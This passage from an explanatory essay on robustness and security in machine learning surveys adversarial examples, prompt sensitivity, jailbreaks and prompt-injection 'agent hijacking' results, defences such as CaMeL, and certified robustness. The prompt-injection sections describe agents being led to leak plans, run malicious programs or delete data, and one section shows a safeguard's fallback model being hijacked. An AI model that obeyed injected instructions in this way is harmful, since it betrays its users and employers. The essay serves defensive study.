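Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Defences that lower standard accuracy make this easier. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues raised the error rate on unaltered images from 4.8% to 12.7%. An attacker submitting random images would need about 21 attempts on average to find an error in the undefended network, but only about 8 in the defended one.

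The defences also did badly when the limits on the attacker changed. Mądry and colleagues had trained a network on handwritten digits that nobody had broken within its L∞ limit of 0.3. When Gilmer and colleagues altered only the background around each digit, with no limit on the size of the change, the network's accuracy fell to 0%. They also drew a single line across each image in a random direction, which required no knowledge of the network and took a median of six tries to cause an error. People could still read the digits in both cases.

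Evidence about actual attackers supports the same conclusion. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers mostly use simple tactics and that security teams have therefore given little priority to defending against adversarial examples. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no real incident caused by adversarial examples.

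Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company whose deep learning system detects phishing pages, which imitate genuine websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages. They found that the great majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small group of the others, they found evasion techniques that specialists had known for decades.

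Researchers usually judge how demanding an attack is by its queries, the number of times the attacker consults the model. This measure omits the attacker's time. In a 2021 contest in evading a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-placed team needed 608 and was the first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal in a hurry might well prefer the third-placed team's approach. Yet of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that four leading security conferences accepted between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

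This evidence has gaps. The researchers ask in their slides whether real attackers compute gradients, and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)". An incident database contains only what somebody noticed and reported, and successful attackers have good reason to avoid notice. The phishing data come from one company and one month. Attackers may also change their methods as software takes over work that once needed a specialist, so the easiest attack in 2022 may not be the easiest now.

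### Fragile models whose errors are hard to exploit

Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection system as having several layers that combine machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block attacks at scale, such as floods of trial messages, and few events reach the deep learning model at the bottom. Because the result depends on several layers and is delayed, a spammer can't easily tell which change to a message affected it. The deep learning model might do very badly on a standard robustness test, but a spammer would have to get past the earlier layers to exploit that.

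Systems that watch a network for intruders offer similar protection. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) considers gradient-based attacks on these systems impractical, because a real attacker cannot see the model's gradients and the systems do not answer queries from outsiders. The model's input features are also closely linked, so an attacker can rarely change one without affecting the others. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that models that change over time are even harder to attack.

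However, an attacker does not need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who repeatedly tries random changes to a file and keeps whichever works best. This search needs feedback from the detector or something similar to it, so it works better against a detector that anyone can use than against one hidden inside a company's network. Even against a hidden detector, an attacker can make simple changes without feedback. According to the 2026 paper on intrusion detection, these changes are easy to generate and are the most practical attacks.

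This kind of protection also depends on the system staying the same. The model still has its weakness, and attackers can exploit it if someone steals the weights or the operator lets customers query the model directly. A car maker can rely on this protection less than Facebook can, because an attacker can buy the same car and study it. Eykholt and colleagues gave this as a reason to assume that the attacker knows the model.

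A fragile model can also be acceptable if the operator expects attackers to fool it. According to Gilmer and colleagues, companies often expect this of learned malware detectors and use them where attackers have little incentive to evade them. For example, a detector might send each piece of malware that has already succeeded to the right experts, so that they can analyze it faster.

### What a test with small changes is good for

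The usual reply to Gilmer and Apruzzese is that small perturbations are a controlled test and shouldn't be expected to resemble real attacks. Gilmer and colleagues themselves report that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended the problem in 2014 as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate. A small enough change leaves the correct label the same, so a program can grade millions of altered images without a person checking what they show. The three researchers hoped that a solution to the toy problem would carry over to harder ones.

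A secure model should at least pass a test of robustness to small changes, because an attacker with more freedom can also make those changes. If a set of allowed changes S′ contains every change in S, and no change in S′ alters the right label, then robust accuracy over S′ cannot be higher than over S. The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench therefore cannot score above 73.71% against an attacker who can make other changes as well as those of up to 8/255.

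This argument applies to a model whose attacker controls every pixel and can find the worst change. It doesn't apply directly to a roadside camera, which may not register a change of 8/255 on a sign, or to an intrusion detector that outsiders cannot query. For those systems, failing the test shows a weakness in the model that an attacker may never be able to exploit.

Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the 2018 critique, disagreed with his colleagues about the test set attack and set out his own view in the paper. He argued that the number of errors a model makes usually matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them, and reuse them against other models. The one-step attack from 2014 produces an error on most undefended models almost every time, although the images it produces are a tiny share of all possible images. Someone who submits random photographs will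 also find an error eventually, but cannot choose which one.

Goodfellow thought developers should weight a model's accuracy under attack and its accuracy without an attacker by how often they expect each situation. In an example reproduced in the paper, one defended model was better than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time and stayed within the assumed limits.

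The hope that solutions would carry over has fared less well. By 2018, the best defences worked essentially by training on the test, and Gilmer and colleagues saw little sign that they helped against other kinds of attack. Taori and colleagues later found a similarly disappointing weak correlation between worst-case robustness and accuracy on new photographs, though their finding concerns natural changes rather than attacks. It seems fair to keep the test as a minimum for models whose inputs an attacker can control closely. Passing it is only weak evidence that a model can withstand attacks using stickers, and no evidence that a system is safe from poisoned data or stolen passwords.

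Vassilev and colleagues conclude that adversarial machine learning is neither a complete solution to any one characteristic of trustworthy AI nor a subset of one. Security also requires conventional computer security to prevent ordinary break-ins. Robustness also requires addressing flaws that cause failures without an attacker, such as inaccuracy, which the taxonomy leaves out. Adversarial machine learning also covers attacks on privacy, such as membership inference, so it does not fit entirely within security or robustness.

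The taxonomy nevertheless describes the ability to withstand attacks on security and privacy as "a property often known as robustness". In that sense, a robust system is by definition secure against the listed attacks. A supplier that advertises a "robust" sign reader may mean this, or only that the model scored well under changes of 8/255. To find out, the road authority could ask where the training data came from, who can alter the model after delivery, and what the warning lights do when the label is wrong.

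## What do the two properties mean for language models and agents?

Researchers have had to redefine robustness and security for language models and the agents built on them, because a limit on pixel changes, such as 8 steps out of 255, cannot be applied to text. A language model takes text, called a prompt, and writes a reply, and nobody can change every word of a prompt by a tiny amount. Suppose the road authority buys an agent that reads contractors' emails, answers questions about them and schedules lane closures.

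### Why the definitions for images don't carry over

Researchers disagree about how to measure the size of a change to a text. One measure is edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. Changing one letter turns "Do not close the left lane" into "Do now close the left lane", which reverses the instruction. "Keep the left lane open" means the same as the original but differs from it by four words. An agent that behaved the same under every one-letter change would therefore be excessively invariant. A test limited to such changes would also miss most of the ways people rephrase a request.

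Another approach uses a second model to turn each text into a list of numbers, then measures the distance between the lists. That distance is only as good as the second model, which may itself place "not" and "now" close together. Tramèr and colleagues showed that a perfect distance measure for images would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, which suggests that no simple formula will solve the problem for text either.

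Most researchers define the allowed changes by the task. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) counts a change as meaning-preserving if the correct answer stays the same and the question still contains everything needed to answer it. This definition works for exam questions, which have known answers, but is harder to apply to a request such as "write a polite reply to this contractor", which has many acceptable answers.

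Comparing outputs is similarly difficult. A classifier's label has either changed or not, but an agent that answers "lane 1" to one wording and "the left-hand lane" to another may have given the same answer twice. A person or program has to decide whether two answers are equivalent, and a poor decision can make a stable model look unstable.

The most important difference for security is that instructions and data arrive in the same stream of text. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains that current agents generally combine the developer's trusted instructions with other material, such as emails and web pages, into one input. The model has to work out from the text itself which parts to obey.

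If a contractor emails "please postpone Monday's closure" and an employee asks the agent for a summary, the agent should mention the request but leave the calendar unchanged. If the employee asks the agent to make whatever changes the contractors want, it should postpone the closure. The email is identical in both cases, but the right response differs because the employee authorised different actions. Measuring the distance between two emails cannot capture that difference.

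### How much does the wording matter?

Early results showed that language models can be very sensitive to how a prompt is formatted. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capital letters, spacing, and the punctuation between a heading like "Passage" and the text after it. They tried ten formats on each of 53 tasks and measured the gap between a model's accuracy in its best format and in its worst. The median gap was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points.

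Using larger models, training them on instructions and adding more worked examples to the prompt did not remove the effect of formatting. It could even change which model looked better. When either the 13-billion-parameter or the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 led by at least two points in one format, the other had a 14% chance of leading by at least two points in a different format. A format that suited one model often did not suit another, so using the same format for every model did not make a comparison fair.

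All these models are now several generations old. The scoring method may also have affected the results. Sclar and colleagues mostly checked which of the permitted answers a model gave the highest probability, without reading what it would have written. A model that tends to write "The correct option is B" may give very low probabilities to "A", "B", "C" and "D" on their own, and a small change in formatting can then change how the four letters rank.

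In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation on seven models, using twelve versions of the instructions for each set of questions. They scored the answers both with traditional methods and with another language model, which was given the correct answer and judged whether the reply matched it. On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 under traditional scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the versions, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the language model as judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The ranking of four openly available models also became much more consistent across prompts, with the average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

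Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring. The comparison is convincing because it used the same models and questions throughout. Careful traditional scoring also worked on mathematics problems, where software could recognise that two differently written expressions were equal.

But individual answers can change while accuracy stays the same, as with the sign classifier that got some signs wrong in haze and others right. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions from each set, under all twelve versions of the instructions. Across all the sets, the model was either always right or always wrong on 73% of the questions. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, that figure was only 52%. An employee who asks the road authority's agent one question cares about that answer, so it matters if the answer varies with the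 instructions, even when the agent's overall accuracy does not.

Romanou and colleagues measured this kind of instability directly. They altered questions from well-known tests with typos, extra spaces, quotation marks, added context and paraphrases, then recorded whether each model still answered correctly. If *pᵢ* is the share of versions of question *i* that a model answers correctly and *p̄* is the average of these shares, the model's brittleness on a test is

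average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) / *p̄*(1 − *p̄*)

The denominator is the total variance in whether answers are correct, and the numerator is the part that comes from differences between versions of the same question. Suppose a model is given four questions. It answers two correctly in every version, gets one wrong in every version, and answers the last correctly in half of its versions. Then *p̄* is 0.625 and the total variance is 0.234. Only the last question contributes to the variance due to wording, which is 0.25 / 4 = 0.0625. The brittleness is therefore about 27%.

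The measured share was roughly half for most of the openly available models and above 25% for the two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. These figures are upper limits on the effect of wording, because the researchers ran each version once and some answers may have changed by chance.

The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost under the most damaging change of each kind, averaged over six sets of multiple-choice questions.

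| Model | Typos, spacing and missing words | Symbols around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrases did little harm to most of these models, which fits Hua and colleagues' findings. This may be because another language model wrote the paraphrases in tidy standard English, which suits language models. Damaged spelling and spacing hurt all of the models. GPT-5 might have done better with more time to reason, although written reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly, reducing its average loss under three of the most damaging changes from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Some of the largest losses, such as Llama's with extra symbols, may partly reflect answers in an unexpected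 form.

Anthropic and OpenAI have released several stronger models since then, whose sensitivity to wording may be different. Two papers from October 2026 suggest that this sensitivity depends on the model and the task. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested four models on questions about what to protect first, such as a watercolour left out in the rain or a dog in a waterproof coat. Across 262 questions, paraphrasing produced no statistically reliable change in how often any model put the living creature first.

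*Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026) tested a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, which had to approve items or pass them on for review. With one wording, the model wrongly approved 1.2% of the items it should have stopped, and with two others it approved all of them. Its accuracy was close to chance whatever the wording. It made few wrong approvals under the first wording because it passed nearly everything on for review, not because it could tell which items to stop. A developer who tested only that wording would have thought the model very safe.

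### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Jailbreaks and prompt injections differ mainly in who the attacker is. In a jailbreak the attacker is the user, while in a prompt injection it is usually someone else and the user is the victim. CAISI calls prompt injection aimed at agents "agent hijacking".

| | Jailbreak | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker** | The user | Someone who can write text that the model will read |
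| **What the attacker achieves** | The model gives help that its developer wanted it to refuse | The model does something that its user did not ask for |
| **Who is harmed** | Often people outside the conversation | Usually the user or the user's employer |
| **Example at the road authority** | An employee gets the agent to explain how to make a weapon | An email makes the agent send confidential plans to a stranger |

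Jailbreaks and prompt injections are defined by what the attacker achieves, not by how the text looks. A successful jailbreak need not resemble any earlier prompt, so it may not be a small perturbation of anything. In a prompt injection, the model may correctly follow an instruction that came from the wrong person.

Jailbreaks and injections both exploit how the model responds to input, so both belong to security and robustness in the broad sense of Wing's questions. An injection that sends out plans breaches confidentiality, one that reschedules a closure breaches integrity, and one that deletes the calendar can also breach availability. Jailbreaks fit these three categories less well, because the information the attacker obtains may not belong to anyone the system is supposed to protect.

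**Safety scores with and without an attack.** MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium that develops AI benchmarks, has compared how models respond to dangerous requests with and without jailbreaks. For text models, testers start with 1,200 prompts in twelve risk categories, written as an ordinary user might write them, and then apply publicly known jailbreaks. MLCommons calls the difference in the share of acceptable replies with and without an attack the Resilience Gap. In version 0.5 of the benchmark, all 39 models, some of which also accepted images, scored worse under attack.

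A small gap is good only if the model was safe to begin with. A model that gives acceptable replies 95% of the time normally and 75% under attack has a gap of 20 points. Another that scores 60% and 58% has a gap of 2 points but is worse in both situations. The relative corruption error for image classifiers has the same problem. The name is also slightly misleading, because the gap measures how much resistance an attack removes, not how the system recovers.

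MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* lists the text results without naming the models, so buyers can't use the results to choose a product. Even without an attack, no model earned the top safety grade. Developers could already have studied the jailbreaks used in the test, and a new one could widen the gap between a model's safety with and without an attack.

Another measure of security is how much an attacker has to spend to bypass a model's safeguards. FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested four leading models in 2026 and, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, estimated the cost of reliably getting each one to assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The cost was less than $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and $24 in Grok's weakest area. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no broadly effective jailbreak that cost less than an estimated $14,000.

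These figures fit the economic meaning of security better than a success rate does. They don't show that an attack on Fable 5 would succeed with slightly more than $14,000, or that a better attack would fail. Having to spend $14,000 would deter a bored teenager, but probably not an organised group intent on building a weapon. The hundredfold difference between models is still informative, especially since FAR.AI says every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack for which a defence exists.

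### How often can attackers hijack an agent?

In January 2025, NIST published tests of an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the most resistant models. The testers used AgentDojo, a collection of simulated workplaces where an agent must complete ordinary tasks while some of the material it reads contains an attack. According to Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* page, the test measures both how many tasks the agent completes and how well it resists attacks. Both measures are necessary because an agent could resist every attack in its email by ignoring all of it.

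The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time in the simulated office. Specialists from the United States and the United Kingdom then developed new attacks for this model, using some of the office tasks to design them and others to test them. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other environments, including a simulated bank, although the specialists had not designed them for those settings.

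Adaptive attacks have exposed weaknesses in language model defences that a fixed set of attacks missed, as they did with image classifiers. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) that adaptive attacks defeated most of them.

CAISI also measured the effect of repeated attempts on five harmful tasks. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. Some tasks were much harder for the attackers than others, which is probably why the rate did not rise further.

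The five tasks also differed greatly in the harm they would cause. One was to send a harmless email to a stranger, while another was to steal the user's largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. The 57% average gives the tasks equal weight. CAISI found that attackers often got the agent to download and run a malicious program, which could enable many other attacks, but less often got it to steal large amounts of data. A road authority would want the figures for each task, since it might be able to tolerate the email.

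A larger test followed in a public competition, where more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports at least one successful attack against every model. The number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and more capable models were not consistently more resistant. Attacks that worked on resistant models tended to work on weaker ones too, but the reverse was not true. Testers who use only attacks developed against a weaker model may therefore overestimate the security of a more resistant one.

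### What the 2026 system cards report

Developers publish many of the newest figures in system cards, the documents that accompany the release of a model. The results depend heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that, according to the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, a prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts in one coding environment. When the agent operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

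In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that organises such competitions. The benchmark contains 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models. A single attempt against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. The success rate after 15 attempts was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others.

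Gray Swan's benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, whereas the 81% in January 2025 came from attacks developed for the model, so the large apparent improvement may partly reflect the difference between the tests. Anthropic warns that static benchmarks can give "a false sense of security", and its card includes several tests with stronger attackers. The table shows Fable 5.1's results. In the coding and computer tests, a program had 200 attempts at each scenario and learned from earlier attempts. In the browser test, the attackers had 10 attempts, using attacks first developed against an older model.

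| Test | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Successful attempts, added safeguards | Scenarios with a success, added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original attacker | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| **Coding, stronger attacker** | **56.87%** | **38 of 40** | **12.80%** | **36 of 40** |
| Operating a computer | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Using a browser | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

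How effective the added safeguards appear depends heavily on the measure used. In the row for the stronger attacker, they reduced the number of successful attempts by more than three-quarters, but the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded fell only from 38 to 36.

This test is very permissive, as Anthropic says. The program practised on the same 40 scenarios that Anthropic then used to measure its success, while a real attacker usually can't see the target's setup and risks discovery with each attempt. The 56.87% therefore doesn't estimate how often criminals hijack coding agents. The 1.0% from the fixed benchmark doesn't either, and it is probably too low for a determined attacker.

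The high figure arose because a safeguard can pass requests that look like dangerous cybersecurity work from Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests. Every successful attack was against the older model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to one. A safeguard meant to stop users from misusing the model had thus left them with a model that outsiders could hijack more easily. Testing only Fable 5.1 would have missed this weakness in the product. Anthropic says it is working on how its safeguards affect one another.

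These figures come from the company that sells the model, even where outsiders ran the tests. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticises the June 2026 card, which covers an earlier version. Its researchers write that the safeguards had become less effective against prompt injection, and that Anthropic disclosed this in the details beneath a reassuring headline. They found comparable declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 and regard the problem as common to leading developers. Fable 5.1 then matched or beat Fable 5 in all of Anthropic's prompt-injection tests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) introduced Fable 5.1's successor on 9 November, so the September figures no longer describe the newest version.

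### Security through the design of the system

If attackers can sometimes fool every model, a developer can try to build the agent so that fooling the model achieves little. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with CaMeL, a system that uses conventional software outside the model to separate instructions from data.

Suppose an employee of the road authority tells the agent, "Send Monday's roadworks plan to the contractor named in the meeting notes." CaMeL handles the request as follows:

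1. A language model that sees only the employee's request writes a short program. Its steps are to open the notes, find the contractor's address, fetch the plan and send it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program one step at a time.
3. To find the address, the interpreter gives the notes to a second language model. This model cannot use any tools, and can only return a value of the kind that the program asked for.
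4. The interpreter attaches a record to each value, showing where it came from and who may see it.
5. Before the interpreter sends the email, it checks these records against a security policy. If the policy forbids the action, the interpreter stops or asks the employee for permission.

Suppose someone has added a sentence to the notes telling the agent to forward every file to a stranger. The model that writes the program never receives that sentence. The second model does and may well follow it, but it cannot send anything, and the program has no step for forwarding files. Someone might instead replace the contractor's address with their own. The program's steps would stay the same, but the plan would go to the wrong person, which is why CaMeL also needs the records and the policy. The interpreter can use the records to trace the address to notes that outsiders can edit, and apply the policy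 to block sending an internal document there without approval.

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot change which steps the agent takes, and that information can go only where the policy allows. This holds no matter how easily an attacker can fool the second model. In this sense CaMeL is a secure system built around a model that is not robust, like the car that misreads a sign but still brakes at the junction because its map contradicts the sign.

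CaMeL does not guarantee that the agent's answers are true. If the employee asks for a summary of the notes and an attacker has inserted a false date for the closure, the summary may repeat that date. Its security guarantee also depends on the interpreter working correctly and on somebody writing a sensible policy. A policy too loose lets private information out, while one too strict interrupts people so often that they may start approving requests without reading them.

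Debenedetti and colleagues also found that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks on AgentDojo with its guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The protection therefore lost about one in twelve of the tasks that the agent could otherwise do. These are likely to be mainly tasks in which the agent can't plan ahead. For example, if an employee says "do whatever the contractor's email asks", the instructions are in the untrusted text, and a system that refuses to take instructions from such text cannot simply obey.

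Whether losing seven percentage points is acceptable depends on the work. An agent that only answers questions about public documents may not need such protection. If an agent can close lanes, the road authority might gladly give up some convenience to know that no email can add a closure to the schedule unless an employee's request involves one. With all safeguards on, no attack hijacked Fable 5.1's browser agent. That result is impressive, but it shows that certain attacks failed, whereas CaMeL's design rules out a type of attack in advance, including versions nobody has thought of yet.

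### How trust benchmarks sort the failures

Two widely used sets of tests try to measure the overall trustworthiness of language models, and they divide these failures differently. *DecodingTrust*, by Boxin Wang and colleagues (2023), examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from eight perspectives, three of which are kinds of robustness. *TrustLLM*, by Huang, Sun and colleagues (2024), tested 16 models on truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics.

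| Failure | *DecodingTrust* | *TrustLLM* |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately altered words cause a wrong answer | Adversarial robustness | Robustness, as "natural noise" |
| An unfamiliar style or topic causes a wrong answer | Out-of-distribution robustness | Robustness |
| Misleading examples in the prompt cause a wrong answer | Robustness to adversarial demonstrations | No separate category |
| A jailbreak produces harmful text | Part of the tests for toxicity, ethics and others | Safety |
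| The model reveals personal data | Privacy | Privacy |
| An email hijacks an agent | No category | No category |

*TrustLLM* treats robustness mainly as stability in ordinary use and puts jailbreaks under safety, so a model that any user can jailbreak may get an excellent robustness score. *DecodingTrust* adds hostile instructions to its tests of toxicity, privacy and other properties instead of putting jailbreaks in a single category. This shows what an attacker could achieve in each area but gives no overall score for resistance. Neither scheme has a "security" heading, although both test for failures that Wing's question about attacks would cover.

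The first row shows that the sorting can be arbitrary. Both collections use AdvGLUE, a set of sentences that researchers altered to mislead language models. *DecodingTrust* counts the results as resistance to an adversary, while *TrustLLM* counts them as tolerance of noise. Because the sentences are the same, a model could score similarly on both, and its developer could cite each score as evidence for a different claim.

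Boxin Wang and colleagues also found that GPT-4 was generally more trustworthy than GPT-3.5 on standard tests but more vulnerable to hostile instructions, perhaps because it followed instructions more precisely. Both models are long out of date, but the finding is still a reason not to rely on average scores alone, since an improvement that makes a model more reliable for honest users can also make it more likely to obey an attacker.

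Both collections predate the wide use of agents, which probably explains why they leave out prompt injection. A road authority that relied on either to choose its agent would learn something about typos, offensive language and leaked personal data. To find out whether a contractor's email could make the agent close a lane, it would have to run a separate test, such as AgentDojo with attacks designed for that agent.

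## Can resistance to attack be proved?

Wing hoped that formal verification, which proves properties of a system mathematically, would give people grounds to trust AI systems. Researchers can now prove that some image classifiers resist small changes to an image, but this is much less than most people mean by "secure". For language models, the best-known theoretical results are about limits on what anyone can guarantee, and they rest on assumptions that may not hold.

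### Wing's scheme and the trouble with D

Formal verification aims to prove that a system M satisfies a property P, written M ⊨ P. For a program whose parts run at the same time, P might be that the parts never get stuck waiting for one another. A proof covers every possible run of the program. If P does not hold, the attempt may produce a counterexample, such as an input that makes the program fail. Engineers often add assumptions about the environment, E, and prove E, M ⊨ P. For instance, a printer driver may work correctly only if the operating system behaves as expected.

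For a learned model M, Wing proposes D, M ⊨ P, meaning that M has property P given assumptions D about the data. M is easy to state exactly because it is a file of weights. For robustness, a developer can also state P exactly, for example that the label stays the same. D is harder to state because it has to describe inputs that nobody has seen yet. For a system that reads roadside signs, these inputs are all the images its camera will take, including those of dirty, snow-covered and vandalised signs.

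Wing suggests describing D as a probability distribution or as a random process that generates inputs, but large real datasets may not fit any common statistical model. D also cannot include all possible data, because a model is only meant to work on data that the real world produces. For example, a model that reads road signs could not find a speed limit in random static.

The reasoning may also be circular, because the developer made assumptions about unseen data when building the model and may repeat them in D. If both the training photographs and D leave out snow-covered signs, the proof may succeed even though the sign reader fails on those signs. Wing asks, "How can we trust the specification of D?", and suggests two partial answers. Statistical methods could check D separately, or engineers could start with a D small enough to inspect by hand and refine it step by step.

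Most robustness proofs so far cover a very small set of inputs D, usually one image and everything within a certain distance of it. Such a proof, called a certificate, shows that no perturbation within that distance changes the model's output. This D can be defined in one line, but the proof does not apply to any image farther away.

### Checking the network itself

One way to certify an image is to analyse the network's calculations. Many networks are built from units called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. If slight changes to the image could make the inputs to 300 of these units either positive or negative, there are up to 2^300 combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. An exact verifier searches these combinations, skipping as many as it can, until it finds a proof or a damaging change. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau,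 Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that this problem is NP-complete, so no known method can solve all large cases in a reasonable time.

Approximate verifiers save time by tracking a range of possible values for each unit. Suppose two units copy the brightness of the same pixel, which can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. Their difference is always zero, but a verifier that tracks only the two ranges has to allow for any difference from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors add up from layer to layer, so the verifier may fail to certify a safe image, although it never certifies an unsafe one.

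A faster kind of approximation uses the Lipschitz constant, the most that a model's scores can change per unit of change in the input. If the constant is L for changes measured by L2 distance, the label cannot change under any perturbation smaller than

(highest score − second-highest score) / (L × √2)

Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a safe value for L, but it is often too large to be useful. Ten layers with a constant of 2 give 2^10 = 1,024, and a lead of 0.5 between the top two scores then certifies a radius of only 0.0003. Researchers therefore build networks in which every layer has a constant of at most 1. The same lead then certifies a radius of 0.35, and computing the certificate takes only one ordinary run of the model. Developers also have to train for large leads, since otherwise the certified radii are valid but close to zero.

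This approach does not carry over easily to language models. They rely on attention layers, which relate each part of a text to the others, and standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Networks built from these layers are called transformers, and Brau and colleagues know of none with certificates as large as those of the best image classifiers built without attention.

### Certifying a vote among noisy copies

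Another method, randomized smoothing, works for any classifier because it doesn't depend on the classifier's internals. Others had already proposed it and proved guarantees for it, but Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the first tight guarantee, meaning that nobody could certify a larger radius from the same information. A program makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and has an ordinary classifier label them all. The most common label becomes the answer. This procedure amounts to a new classifier, called the smoothed classifier.

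The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ for each value in the image. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's answer then stays the same under every perturbation with an L2 size below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, then Φ⁻¹(pA) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

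The proof works because moving the image slightly also moves the cloud of noisy copies slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. Cohen and colleagues identified the ordinary classifier that would lose the most votes from such a move. It has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Even with that classifier, the share of votes for the original label after a change of size s is Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − s/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

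| Size of the change (L2) | Smallest possible share of votes for the original label |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 91% |
| 1.0 | 63% |
| 1.16 | 50% |

At 50%, another label could win. Ford and colleagues assumed a flat boundary to simplify their noise calculation. Cohen and colleagues proved that a flat boundary is the worst case, so their guarantee holds for a real boundary of any shape, though only for the smoothed classifier.

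Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so a program has to estimate it from a sample of noisy copies, and a small chance remains that the certificate is wrong. Suppose a tester accepts a 0.1% chance of error and all 10,000 noisy copies get the same label. The tester can conclude only that pA is at least 0.9993, which limits R to about 1.6 for σ = 0.5. With 100,000 copies, the limit rises only to about 1.9. Cohen and colleagues used up to 100,000 copies for each ImageNet photograph. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 photographs this way takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, or nearly two minutes per photograph, which is too slow for a car approaching a junction.

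### How much researchers can certify

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model labels correctly with a certificate of at least a given size. The table shows ImageNet results, with each model's accuracy on unaltered images in brackets.

| Size of the change (L2) | Cohen and colleagues, smoothing, 2019 | Best smoothing results in a 2025 study | Lipschitz network, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
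| 0.14 | – | – | 41.2% (57.0%) |
| 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 74% (79%) | – |
| 1.0 | 37% (57%) | 64% (79%) | 22.4% (41.0%) |
| 2.0 | 19% (57%) | 40% (68%) | – |
| 3.0 | 12% (44%) | 29% (68%) | – |

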